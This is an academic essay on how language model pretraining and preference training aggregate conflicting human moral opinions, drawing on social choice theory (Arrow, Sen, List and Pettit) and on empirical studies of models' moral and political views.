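Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. If models simply reproduced frequencies, the correct answer would get half the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct answer got 48.8% in a model with 86 million parameters and between 49.3% and 50.7% in models of up to about 3 billion parameters, so being correct gave it no advantage. When 60% of the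 solutions followed the false rule, the models gave the false solution a better score on 72% of the problems. When 80% did, the models gave it a better score on 90% of them.

When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the correct answer got a larger share of the probability than its frequency. Measured against every wrong answer that the errors could have produced, its share was 59% in the model with 86 million parameters and about 55% to 57% in the larger models. Krestnikov first proposed that random errors take more information to store, but further experiments did not support this explanation. The results seem to depend on whether a model can predict the errors, with at least one unexplained exception, in which a consistent false rule still lost some probability to the correct answer.

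If something similar holds for moral text, authors whose judgments follow a simple principle could influence a model more than the same number of authors who judge case by case, even if everyone wrote the same amount. A thousand people who all condemn lying for the same reason are easier to predict than a thousand particularists who excuse it in different circumstances. Extending the result to moral text is speculative, because Krestnikov's models were small and arithmetic has right answers that a model can learn to compute.

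Frequency also seems to matter much less for any single answer in a large model than it does in these experiments. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) followed OLMo-7B, an open model, through its training and counted how often short phrases ending in the correct answers to factual questions occurred in a sample of its training text. Rarity was the best predictor of how the model's preference for the correct answer changed, but it explained only about 2% of the variation. Phrase counts are a crude measure of how many authors accept a claim, so this is weak evidence against vote ratios, though it does show that they would be hard to detect in ordinary text.

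### Opinions in real training text

The closest thing to a test with real opinions concerns politics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the training texts of three families of open models with the models' own positions on eight issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. They sampled hundreds of thousands of documents and used a language model to label the political ones as supporting or opposing each policy. The score for a set of texts is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their total. It ranges from −1 to 1, counts each document equally and leaves out documents that take no position.

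One study measured a model's position by asking it to respond to 239 statements from European voting advice websites, such as one about free childcare. The study used 72 versions of each statement and question, and drew 30 answers for each version.

The scores for texts and models had an average correlation of 0.88. The correlation between OLMo 3's main pretraining texts and the model trained on them was already 0.92 before any post-training. For Pythia, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to Pythia's many invalid answers.

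These high correlations don't show that the models learned vote ratios. A model that always took the majority's side, and took it more strongly when the majority was larger, would also produce a high correlation. Each correlation rests on only eight issues. The scores of the four sets of pretraining texts also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's positions would probably have matched texts it had never seen almost as well as the texts it was trained on. Ceron and colleagues say their results show an association, not a cause. They looked at broad issues one at a time, so they did not test whether models contradict themselves on linked statements.

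*One Model, Many Morals* found that only about 3% of the words in OLMo-2's English answers to moral questions overlapped with matching passages in its training text, and concluded that the model was generalizing rather than copying. The paper did not count how many passages took each side, so its results are compatible with vote ratios and with most alternatives to them. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' moral scores with surveys of people in many countries. Some models agreed well with the surveys in many countries, while others had correlations near zero or negative. But survey respondents are not the people who wrote the training text, so a model could match that text perfectly and still disagree with a survey.

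*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) directly controls each opinion's share of the training examples, which are in natural language. It uses sets of question-and-answer examples in which one group's opinion makes up from 0% to 100% of the answers, in steps of 10 points, and an opposing group's opinion makes up the rest. Three models that had only been through pretraining were trained on these sets. This can show how a model's preferences change with the share of examples on each side. However, it applies to post-training, when a model already has the opinions it picked up from a far larger body of text.

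No one appears to have repeated Betz and Richardson's test with moral text, though the materials exist. Developers have published the pretraining texts of some models, and Ceron and colleagues' method of labelling documents could be used on moral statements. A researcher could count the documents in which writers discussing lying accept each of P, Q and C, ask a model without post-training about each statement separately, and check whether its probabilities match the counts. The researcher could also count how many of those writers state a verdict together with their premises.

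## Preference training and the arguments from Arrow and Sen

A pretrained model may learn roughly how common each opinion is, but developers then change it through preference training, which combines people's opinions in a different way. Critics have applied two theorems about collective choice to this stage, Arrow's and one by the economist Amartya Sen. Their implications for preference training depend on how the reward model's scores combine the raters' preferences.

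### How scores combine preferences

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b as

exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))),

which is another way of writing σ(r(a) − r(b)), the rule given earlier. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, taking all the comparisons together. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, point out that the reward model doesn't know who made each choice. It therefore treats two raters who disagree on principle like one rater who wavers.

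Suppose 100 raters compare three pieces of advice for the person facing the murderer: lie, stay silent or tell the truth. Fifty-five rank lying first, silence second and the truth last. The other 45, who would never lie, rank silence first, the truth second and lying last. The table shows how often each answer wins. Only differences between scores matter, so the score for lying is set to 0.

| Answer | Wins against lying | Wins against silence | Wins against truth | Average | Fitted score |
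|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Stay silent | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| Tell the truth | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

Silence gets the highest score, although a majority of raters rank lying first. With these scores, the formula predicts that 63% of raters prefer silence to lying, but only 45% do.

The error comes from fitting all the comparisons at once. In the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. For silence, the predictions are 63% against lying and 82% against the truth, which average 72.5%, the same as the actual figures. A higher score means a higher predicted average, so the answer with the best actual average must have the highest score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof and traces the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by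 Ernst Zermelo.

Ranking answers by their average win rate is equivalent to a voting rule called the *Borda count*. With three answers, each rater gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Silence gets 145 points, lying 110 and the truth 45. The rule favours answers that few people dislike over answers that a narrow majority ranks first.

The outcome also depends on which answers the raters see. If they compare only lying and silence, lying wins by 55 to 45. Adding the truth, which nobody ranks first, puts silence ahead. Adding reworded copies of an answer can also change the result. Suppose the raters compare nine nearly identical versions of "stay silent" with one version each of the other two answers, and split evenly between any two of the nine. Each version of silence now wins 54.5% of its comparisons, and lying comes first with 55%. Halpern and colleagues think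 near-duplicates are a particular problem in preference training because a language model writes the candidate answers and often produces many variants of one idea.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 55 who favour lying claimed to prefer the truth to silence, lying would win with 110 points, against 100 for the truth and 90 for silence. Siththaranjan and colleagues list this incentive to misreport among the main consequences of their result.

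Many developers record only the majority's choice in each comparison and discard the size of the split. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Lying wins both of its contests, so it ranks first. The same 100 raters can therefore produce advice to lie or to stay silent, depending on whether developers keep the size of the split. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) propose training penalties that approximate different voting rules, so that developers can choose the rule deliberately.

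The Borda result assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, that there are unlimited comparisons, and that each answer can have any score. Then the scores respect any unanimous preference. Actual reward models compute scores from features of the answers, which limits the rankings they can produce. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three answers whose single feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. If the score is a multiple of that feature, the middle answer can never come first, even if every rater puts it first.

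Nasipuri and colleagues also report a general proof by Luise Ge and others that fitting such linear scores with the Bradley–Terry formula can reverse a unanimous preference. The fit depends most on the comparisons that most affect the total penalty, and the unanimous one may not be among them. A fitting method that directly penalizes reversals produced about 16% fewer violations of majority and unanimous preferences on one set of real comparisons.

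The last step can magnify whatever the scores get wrong. In the standard method, the ideal result is a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability before this step) × exp(β r),

where β measures how hard the developers push towards high scores. If lying and silence start out equally likely, β = 1 makes silence 1.7 times as likely as lying, and β = 10 makes it about 200 times as likely. Pretraining tends to preserve a view's share of the text, but preference training can almost eliminate a view that most raters hold.

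### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, treats raters as voters and applies Arrow's theorem to them. In the ideal case, Bradley–Terry scores meet three of Arrow's four conditions. The Borda result shows that they violate the fourth, which requires the ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. For example, adding the truth to the list reversed the order of lying and silence. Arrow's theorem shows that any method must violate at least one of the conditions, not that preference training is impossible or undemocratic.

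Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can align a model while treating all raters equally. This is true in the sense that several rules treat raters equally, and none of them meets all of Arrow's conditions. The choice of rule matters, as one of Mishra's examples shows. In it, 30% of raters rank three answers 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Majorities prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, so every ranking goes against some majority. The Borda count puts answer 2 first, although 55% prefer answer 1 to it. Mishra wants developers to publish their voting rules, which seems reasonable.

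A cycle like this may not show up in the scores at all. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) considers three answers where raters prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each by two to one. To match these preferences, the score would have to fall by about 0.69 at every step and still end at its starting value, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, because each wins half of its comparisons on average. A reward model that represented two of the answers identically would avoid the cycle, but it would lose a difference that matters to the raters.

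### What Sen's theorem rules out

Sen's theorem concerns individual rights. In his original story, a prude and a lewd person consider who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the lewd person read it. The lewd person would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

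If each man decides whether he himself reads the book, "nobody reads it" beats "the prude reads it", and "the lewd person reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd person reading it, so each option loses to another. Sen proved that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences while also letting at least two people each decide one matter of their own.

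Mishra adapts the story to three outputs about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not fascist, and that the question is complicated. Rater A ranks them complicated, fascist, not fascist. Rater B ranks them not fascist, complicated, fascist. These rankings don't produce a contradiction. If A decides between "complicated" and "fascist", and B decides between "not fascist" and "complicated", the resulting order is not fascist, complicated, fascist. This agrees with the only preference the raters share, for "complicated" over "fascist". A contradiction would arise if B ranked the outputs fascist, not fascist, complicated, which would give the two raters the same preferences as Sen's characters.

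Sen's theorem still applies to preference training that adds protected choices. Standard training avoids the conflict Sen describes because it gives no rater the final say on anything. Mishra infers that any system trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. But the theorem shows only that some combinations of preferences cause the conflict, not that every population has them. Mishra's suggestion of separate models for particular groups would let people avoid answers they dislike, but it wouldn't resolve the conflict in Sen's story, because each man there cares about what the other reads.

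### Groups with conflicting moral codes

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, argue more directly that no single model can satisfy groups with different moralities. Each group judges every action acceptable or unacceptable. A model is universally aligned in a situation if it takes only actions that every group accepts. They assume that each group is consistent, that two groups disagree about some action, and that every action the model might take is acceptable to at least one group. Their first proposition is that no model can then be universally aligned.

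The assumptions don't establish this, since groups that disagree about one action may agree on another. The two blocks of raters disagree about lying to the murderer, but both might find silence acceptable. A model that always recommended silence would then be universally aligned. The argument needs the stronger assumption that no available action is acceptable to everyone, but then the conclusion follows immediately from the definition of universal alignment.

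The second proposition covers an extreme case where each group accepts exactly one action and no two groups accept the same one. Habib and colleagues claim that a model that maximizes total welfare will choose each action equally often and so be misaligned with every group. They base the equal split on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that any reasonable method of picking one winner sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. Neither the theorem nor maximizing welfare implies an equal split. Exactly one group accepts each action, so total welfare is the same for every mixture of actions. Always choosing the action the first group accepts would produce the same total and fully satisfy that group.

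An equal split does follow if the method must treat all groups and all actions alike. But the paper's definition counts even a small chance of an unacceptable action as misalignment, so the equal split in the example is misaligned with every group. The same is true of any mixture of two or more actions, including the lottery that draws one author's outlook at random.

The third proposition in Habib and colleagues' paper supports a stronger conclusion than they draw from it. Suppose each group gives its favourite action a value of 1 and every other action a small value ε, and needs an average value of at least τ to be satisfied. They show that an equal split fails every group once there are more than (1 − ε)/(τ − ε) groups. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.4, this happens with four groups. But whatever mixture the model uses, the average value across the four groups is 0.325, so at least one group must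 fall short. This limit applies to every policy, not only an equal split, though it assumes that no compromise, such as silence, would be tolerable to all the groups.

### Rankings and linked statements

These arguments concern a choice among answers to a single question, whereas List and Pettit's theorem concerns logically connected statements. Dietrich and List derived Arrow's theorem from their own theorem on judgment aggregation, but the two problems arise at different points in training, and a model can avoid one and still have the other.

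Suppose the 100 authors from the original lying example become raters. They choose between yes and no on three separate prompts: whether the murderer has no right to the truth (P), whether the lie would prevent a serious wrong (Q), and whether lying is permissible (C). Cycles need at least three options, so Arrow's problem can't arise, and the Borda count follows the majority. The fitted scores favour yes on P by 0.71 points, yes on Q by 0.71 and no on C by 0.66. The model has learned each majority preference correctly, but its three preferred answers contradict one another.

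Optimizing strongly for high scores makes this worse. If yes and no start out equally likely on each prompt and β is 10, the model gives the inconsistent combination more than 99% of the time, compared with about 30% if a new author were drawn for each question. The training penalty doesn't discourage the inconsistency, because each comparison involves answers to only one prompt. The reward model might still link the prompts if it had learned that link elsewhere.

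Now suppose a single prompt asks for a complete position on P, Q and C, and raters compare only the four consistent positions. The model's answer will be consistent whichever position gets the highest score. But there are four options, so Arrow's theorem applies, and the winner may depend on which positions the raters see.

### What social choice theory offers instead

Conitzer and colleagues warn that naive pooling can produce cyclical preferences and logically inconsistent conclusions, but they see these dangers as reasons to use social choice theory. They argue that the field's main lesson since Arrow is to let the ranking of two options depend partly on other options. Many methods do this. In the paper's example, 23 voters rank A, B and C, and three respectable methods each produce a different order and a different winner.

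They propose making this choice an explicit part of training. Developers could have a jury rank several answers to each prompt, then combine the rankings with a chosen voting rule before training a reward model. Alternatively, a model could predict how people with particular characteristics would rate an answer, and developers could combine its predictions for a representative sample of the public. This would also help with a problem that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises, that pooling the choices of unrepresentative contractors doesn't yield society's preferences.

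Some voting rules also make it harder to gain by exaggerating. Suppose three raters honestly score an answer 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The first rater can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6.

These remedies mostly deal with competing answers to one prompt, so they don't prevent contradictions between prompts. One exception might be a proposal in which raters explain their rankings using a fixed list of principles. The system would learn to rate answers by each principle separately and then learn how to combine those ratings. Keeping reasons separate from overall ratings resembles the premise-based rule, though the proposal doesn't require consistent results.

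The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes newer methods that avoid reducing people's preferences to one score. A *maximal lottery* picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat it on average in majority comparisons. When three answers form a cycle, each beating the next by two to one, it gives each a one-third chance. In the example with 55 and 45 raters, it always recommends lying, because a majority prefers lying to each alternative. Another method trains several reward models whose combined choices match the raters' split, so that each model can represent a coherent outlook.

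No voting rule can recover information that raters never gave. A 50–50 split might mean that nobody cares or that two camps strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater can't distinguish these cases, though two can under some assumptions about people's preferences.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to pooling preferences at all. A rater who picks the less harmful answer is applying a particular standard, and may prefer a different answer overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have people agree on standards for each kind of AI system.

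Mixing standards can change which responses a reward model prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons in which raters had looked for helpful answers, one on comparisons in which raters had looked for harmless answers, and one on both. On prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, the model trained on harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful response 4% of the time, the one trained on helpfulness comparisons 52%, and the one trained on both 25%.

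### Weights that change with context

Pooling can also override a unanimous judgment when the weight on each moral view depends on the situation. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes a firefighting robot in a hospital that can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Two moral theories score the options, and each theory's initial weight is the share of people who hold it.

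| | Score for left room | Weight for left room | Score for right room | Weight for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted average | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories favour the left room, but the weighted average favours the right. The weights differ between the rooms because the robot has little computing power. Predicting the value of the insulin takes calculation under both theories, so both lose reliability equally for the left room. For the right room, two-level utilitarianism can use a simple rule about saving lives, so its weight rises. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods that adjust weights in this way can override unanimous judgments.

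They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they don't regard it as a defect. Their view has some merit, since both theories favour the insulin partly because of an unreliable prediction. But the method chooses the right room because the theory that gives high scores to both rooms gets more weight on that one, not because the prediction is doubtful. Subtracting 2 from both of that theory's scores would leave its preference unchanged, but the averages would become 1.4 and 0.87, and the left room would win. When the weights are the same for every option, as linear pooling requires, a unanimous preference always survives.

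Something similar can happen in preference training if different people judge different comparisons. Suppose all 100 raters prefer silence to the truth, but 55 favour lying and 45 oppose it. If the 55 compare only lying with silence and the 45 compare only lying with the truth, lying always beats silence and the truth always beats lying, so the fitted scores rank the truth above silence. If every rater judged both comparisons, silence and the truth would tie. The scores would reflect the unanimous preference only if raters also compared silence with the truth directly.

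## Universal domain and anonymity in training

Two of List and Pettit's three conditions, universal domain and anonymity, concern the people whose judgments are aggregated. In training, universal domain depends on what those people think, and anonymity depends on how much weight each person's judgments get.

### Opinions that line up

Pretraining satisfies universal domain in the sense that it runs on any text. A developer who trained a model on 100 essays would get a model whatever the authors thought, even if some of them contradicted themselves. But real authors might never produce any of the combinations of judgments that cause problems for aggregation.

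List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, identified a pattern of opinion that avoids the trouble, the unidimensional alignment mentioned earlier, in which people can be lined up with the supporters of each proposition all on one side. Here are five people, lined up from the readiest to excuse the lie to the murderer to the least ready:

| | P | Q | C |
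|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | accept | accept | accept |
| Person 2 | accept | accept | accept |
| Person 3 | accept | reject | reject |
| Person 4 | reject | reject | reject |
| Person 5 | reject | reject | reject |
| Majority | accept | reject | reject |

The majority's position is exactly that of person 3, who stands in the middle. The supporters of each proposition fill the line from one end, so they include person 3 exactly when there are at least three of them. The majority therefore accepts whatever person 3 accepts, and is consistent because person 3 is. With an even number of people, two share the middle, and the majority accepts whatever both of them accept. Any proposition on which those two disagree is tied.

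List proved that when profiles are restricted to aligned ones, majority voting is the only rule that treats all people and all propositions alike and always gives a rational result, ties aside.

The 100 authors in the lying example can't form such a line. The 33 who reject P would have to stand at one end and the 33 who reject Q at the other, which would leave the 34 who accept both premises in the middle, with opponents of C on both sides.

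For this agenda, alignment fails if the group includes one person who accepts both premises, one who accepts only P and one who accepts only Q. Any large body of writing about lying will include all three views, especially since P is about rights and Q is about consequences, and people doubt them for unrelated reasons. List and Pettit suggested that discussion could produce alignment. People whose writing is used for training do argue with one another, but many of them are dead and can no longer change their views.

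### How often majorities contradict themselves

Alignment guarantees consistency but isn't necessary for it. If 60 authors accepted both premises, 20 accepted only P and 20 accepted only Q, they wouldn't be aligned, but the majority would consistently accept P, Q and C. The contradiction arises only when more than half accept P, more than half accept Q, and fewer than half accept both.

*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2001) estimates how often this happens by assuming that each person independently adopts one of the four consistent positions, with the same probabilities for everyone. The table gives the chance of a contradiction for some choices of these probabilities.

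| Accept both | Only P | Only Q | Neither | 3 people | 101 people | 1,001 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 9.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% | 9.8% | 33.6% | 54.3% |
| 24% | 27% | 25% | 24% | 9.7% | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| 55% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 13.2% | 15.6% | 0.1% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1% | 21.6% | 99.9% | about 100% |

When all four positions are equally likely, a large group accepts P half the time and, independently, Q half the time, but almost never C, so the chance of a contradiction is about 25%. Small changes in expected support have a large effect. In the second row, each premise has an expected 51% support, so the chance of a contradiction approaches 100% as the group grows. In the third row, expected support for Q is only 49%, and the chance approaches zero. The last row is close to the lying example.

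A large group can also contradict itself because its members are fairly good judges. Suppose that P and Q are both true and that each person has a 60% chance of judging each one correctly. About 60% will accept each premise, but only 36% will accept both. List shows that in large groups a contradiction becomes almost certain if this accuracy is between 50% and about 71%, and very unlikely if it is higher.

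The published version, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005), also considers the case where every division of the group among the positions is equally likely. For a very large group, about one in eight of these divisions produces an inconsistent collective judgment.

The assumption that everyone has the same probabilities is unrealistic. In *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, Liu and Xia (2021) let the probabilities differ between people and calculated the best and worst cases. If everyone has some chance of holding each position, and the verdict depends on two premises as in the lying example, the likelihood of a contradiction either shrinks exponentially as the group grows or stays above some fixed level. For example, it shrinks if each person has either a 64% or a 70% chance of accepting both premises and is equally likely to hold each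 of the other positions. It stays above a fixed level if each person's probabilities match either the first row of the table, with a 25% chance of accepting both premises, or the last row, with a 32% chance.

In a body of text with thousands of authors, chance matters much less than the actual share of people holding each view. Liu and Xia say that a lack of datasets has limited empirical work on how often the contradiction occurs, partly because many of the groups that vote this way, such as courts, are private and rarely make decisions. These calculations show that the region of opinion that produces the contradiction isn't small, but they don't show how often moral opinion falls within it.

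### What filtering does

Developers filter text before training, for example to remove abuse or spam. Filtering could make the majority judgments in the training data more consistent or less consistent. Suppose that, of 100 authors, 52 accept both premises, 24 accept only P and 24 accept only Q. Majorities then accept P, Q and the conclusion C, that the lie is permissible, which is consistent. If a filter against text that encourages deception removes ten of the 52, then 66 of the remaining 90 authors accept each premise but only 42 accept C, so the majority judgments become inconsistent.

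In the lying example, removing everyone who accepts only Q would make the remaining authors aligned. Of the 67 left, 34 accept both premises and the verdict, so the majority permits the lie. But this achieves consistency by excluding everyone who thinks that murderers have a right to the truth. Unlike discussion, which changes people's minds and leaves each of them a vote, filtering takes votes away without changing anyone's mind. It therefore gives up anonymity, although it looks like a restriction on the domain.

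### Authors with unequal votes

Anonymity holds among authors only if each has one vote, which pretraining doesn't ensure. In the lying example, 34 permitters accept both premises, 33 doubters accept only P because they doubt that the lie would help, and 33 absolutists accept only Q because they think everyone has a right to the truth. If people have unequal votes, P fails only if absolutists hold more than half of the votes, Q fails only if doubters do, and C passes only if permitters do. So the majority's judgments are inconsistent unless one group holds more than half of the votes, in which case they match that group's views on all three propositions.

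The table applies this rule to some invented changes in the weights.

| Change | Permitters | Doubters | Absolutists | Majority position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 34.0% | 33.0% | 33.0% | P, Q, not-C |
| Absolutists' essays are 2.5 times as long | 22.7% | 22.1% | 55.2% | not-P, Q, not-C |
| One permitter's essay appears 34 times | 50.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% | P, Q, C |
| 90% of the text is in English | 32.4% | 53.0% | 14.6% | P, not-Q, not-C |
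| A filter removes the absolutists | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% | P, Q, C |
| Six of ten raters are doubters | 20.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% | P, not-Q, not-C |

The English row assumes that 50 of the 100 authors write in English, and that 29 of those 50 are doubters, 16 are permitters and five are absolutists. The last row applies to preference training, where ten raters replace the authors and the other four split evenly between permitters and absolutists. Every change produces a consistent set of majority judgments, but the changes produce three different sets, even though nobody has changed their mind about lying.

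By the earlier result about dictatorships, unequal weights would solve the problem only if they let one person decide everything. For example, giving permitters 45% of the votes, doubters 30% and absolutists 25% would breach anonymity, and the majority judgments would still be inconsistent.

The author whose essay appears 34 times does not decide every question regardless of what the others write. The result is consistent only because the other 99 authors are evenly divided. If they were 20 permitters, 45 doubters and 34 absolutists, the 34 copies would bring the permitters to 54 votes out of 133, and the contradiction would return. The author decides every question only when the copies outnumber all the other essays, which takes at least 100 copies against 99. A model that took all its answers from one consistent essay would also be consistent, whatever everyone else had written.

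Anonymity is appealing because it treats people alike, and a person who posts the same opinion 34 times has no better claim to be heard than one who posts it once. Counting essays as the voters would preserve anonymity among essays if they were all the same length, since swapping the positions of any two would not change the totals, but it would give more weight to people who post more often.

### Whose moral views the models match

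Comparing finished models with groups of people gives some idea of whose opinions influenced the models, but it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

A first question is whether a model reflects everyone in a single community. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Moral Dilemma Dataset, built from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and others judge whether the poster was in the wrong. It contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments with written reasons. Because models are trained on a lot of Reddit text, Russo and colleagues had a model rewrite each dilemma and kept only those that no longer resembled posts from the forum.

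They then asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of each model's answers that did. The best family of models, OpenAI's GPT, had an average gap of 0.25, equivalent to 70% for people and 45% for a model. Drawing answers from all the models in turn reduced the gap to 0.22. The models matched people well when people agreed. In the most divided cases, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models, which often gave mostly the same judgment. A model that always gave the same answer would have a gap of 0.5 in an evenly split case, so the GPT models fell between matching the split and always taking one side.

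The models' reasons were also narrower than people's. The models' ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine of the ten values were on both lists. A model's answers can therefore be much less varied than the opinions of people like those it learned from. This isn't evidence that some commenters counted for more than others, because a majority vote treats everyone equally and still leaves the minority out of the answer. Asking the models to reason from values that people had often raised on the same topic improved the match with people's judgments by 64.3%.

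Differences between countries are better evidence of unequal weights. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two moral surveys to ten American and ten Chinese models, 20 times in each condition. They compared the models' answers with those of roughly 1,000 people on one survey and 5,200 on the other, about half from each country. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On one survey, the Chinese models leaned towards American views slightly less than the American models did, but this difference was about a tenth as large as the overall lean. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced the lean only a little.

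The Chinese models' lean towards American views suggests that American developers' post-training choices aren't the only cause. Training on the same mostly English text could explain it, but so could shared training methods. The supply of text can be uneven. Reddit, for example, had 48.0 million daily users in the United States in late 2024 and 53.7 million in the rest of the world, according to company figures in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* by Li, Kang and De Bie (2026). Later training stages may add their own skew. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) cites work showing that the datasets used in those stages under-represent many groups.

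*One Model, Many Morals* tested 13 open models on dilemmas in six languages and compared their answers with those of native speakers of each language. On a score where 1 is a perfect match, the models got 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The low Hindi score may mean that models don't give much more weight to Hindi writers when asked a question in Hindi, though some of the gap may come from weaker language skills rather than from the pooling of foreign opinions.

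Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o mini survey questions in the languages of each country surveyed. Its answers varied by language, but they best matched the survey responses from Western European and English-speaking countries. They also differed less between Western and non-Western countries than the survey responses did. The model therefore did not give each country's own opinions their full weight.

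The language of a question can also change a model's verdict on the same facts. Li and colleagues gave models 847 Reddit dilemmas and 1,048 Chinese ones, in both English and Chinese, and told nine of the models which language to reason in. Changing the reasoning language moved the share of cases in which a model blamed the narrator by about 7 percentage points, and changing the language of the story moved it by about 3.5. The share of individual verdicts that flipped between conditions reached 16% in the most consistent model and 37% in the least consistent.

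The models were generally more lenient in Chinese, but they ranked considerations such as harm and loyalty in nearly the same order of importance. This looks more like a change in severity than a shift to drawing on a different group of authors. The models' reasoning in Chinese was also only about a quarter as long, so less reasoning may explain the difference. Whatever the cause, someone who asks about the premises in English and the verdict in Chinese could get a contradiction that neither language would produce alone.

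### One character as the authority

If unequal weights don't guarantee consistency but following one person does, developers might do best to give the model a single character. Many developers already try to do this, and according to the persona selection account described earlier, post-training has that effect. This resembles List and Pettit's authority strategy, in which a group lets one person decide. They compare it to the implicit authority of a company's directors and suggest that the group's members could keep a right of appeal.

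The resemblance would be closest if the character were, in effect, one of the 100 authors, but developers choose traits, such as honesty and helpfulness, that many of the 100 share. Two equally honest characters could disagree about the lie, one rejecting it because everyone has a right to the truth and the other making an exception for murderers. If post-training doesn't settle the character's opinion, the model still has to fill it in from the pooled text, and the contradiction can return.

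Developers could instead decide all the character's moral views themselves, perhaps by writing down principles. This would satisfy anonymity among the authors, because swapping their judgment sets can't change an answer that doesn't depend on them. But it would breach systematicity, because whether a proposition was adopted would depend on its content and not on which authors accept it. It could also overrule the authors when they all agreed, which an authority chosen from among them could never do.

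Some evidence suggests that finished models behave like individuals. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, asked seven older models to assign blame in 10,826 Reddit dilemmas, and repeated each question two or three times. Each model usually agreed with itself but often disagreed with the others, while their combined judgments came close to the Reddit consensus. But an authority has to give compatible answers to linked questions, which is harder than giving the same answer to the same question twice.

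The character may also differ from the people it supposedly represents. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026, *Worldviews in Large Language Models*) surveyed Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The pretrained version scored within the human range on three of the four scales and just below it on the fourth. After post-training, the model described the world as less good, less safe and less alive, and fell below the human range on all three scales. The survey measured general beliefs about the world rather than moral verdicts, and the comparison covers only one pair of models. But it suggests that post-training can select a character well away from the middle of the line, whereas majority voting among aligned people adopts the middle person's views.

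The character is not fixed either. Using a separate survey of 119 positions about human nature, knowledge and morality, Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that a one-sentence instruction could change a model's answers. Telling the models that they were tax accountants moved them towards accepting hierarchy. Telling them that they helped clients evade taxes changed more of their positions, including moral and social ones.

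## Systematicity and the order of questions

Systematicity combines independence and neutrality. Independence means that only the support for a statement affects the group's judgment on it. Neutrality means that the group treats every statement alike. The premise-based rule breaks independence by design, but training a model can break both conditions even when no one has chosen a rule.

### Statements that few people discuss

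Suppose that 67 of the 100 authors accept P and 67 accept Q, as before, but that all 100 write about P and only six write about Q, four for it and two against. About 67% of the essays on each statement support it. But when a statement is rarely discussed, a model's probability for it also reflects what the text contains about similar statements. If authors accept claims resembling P and Q 30% of the time, and this background counts for as much as 20 essays, the model's probability is (67 + 6)/(100 + 20), or 61%, for P and (4 + 6)/(6 + 20), or 38%, for Q. Its most likely answers are therefore yes to P and no to Q, although equally many authors accept each.

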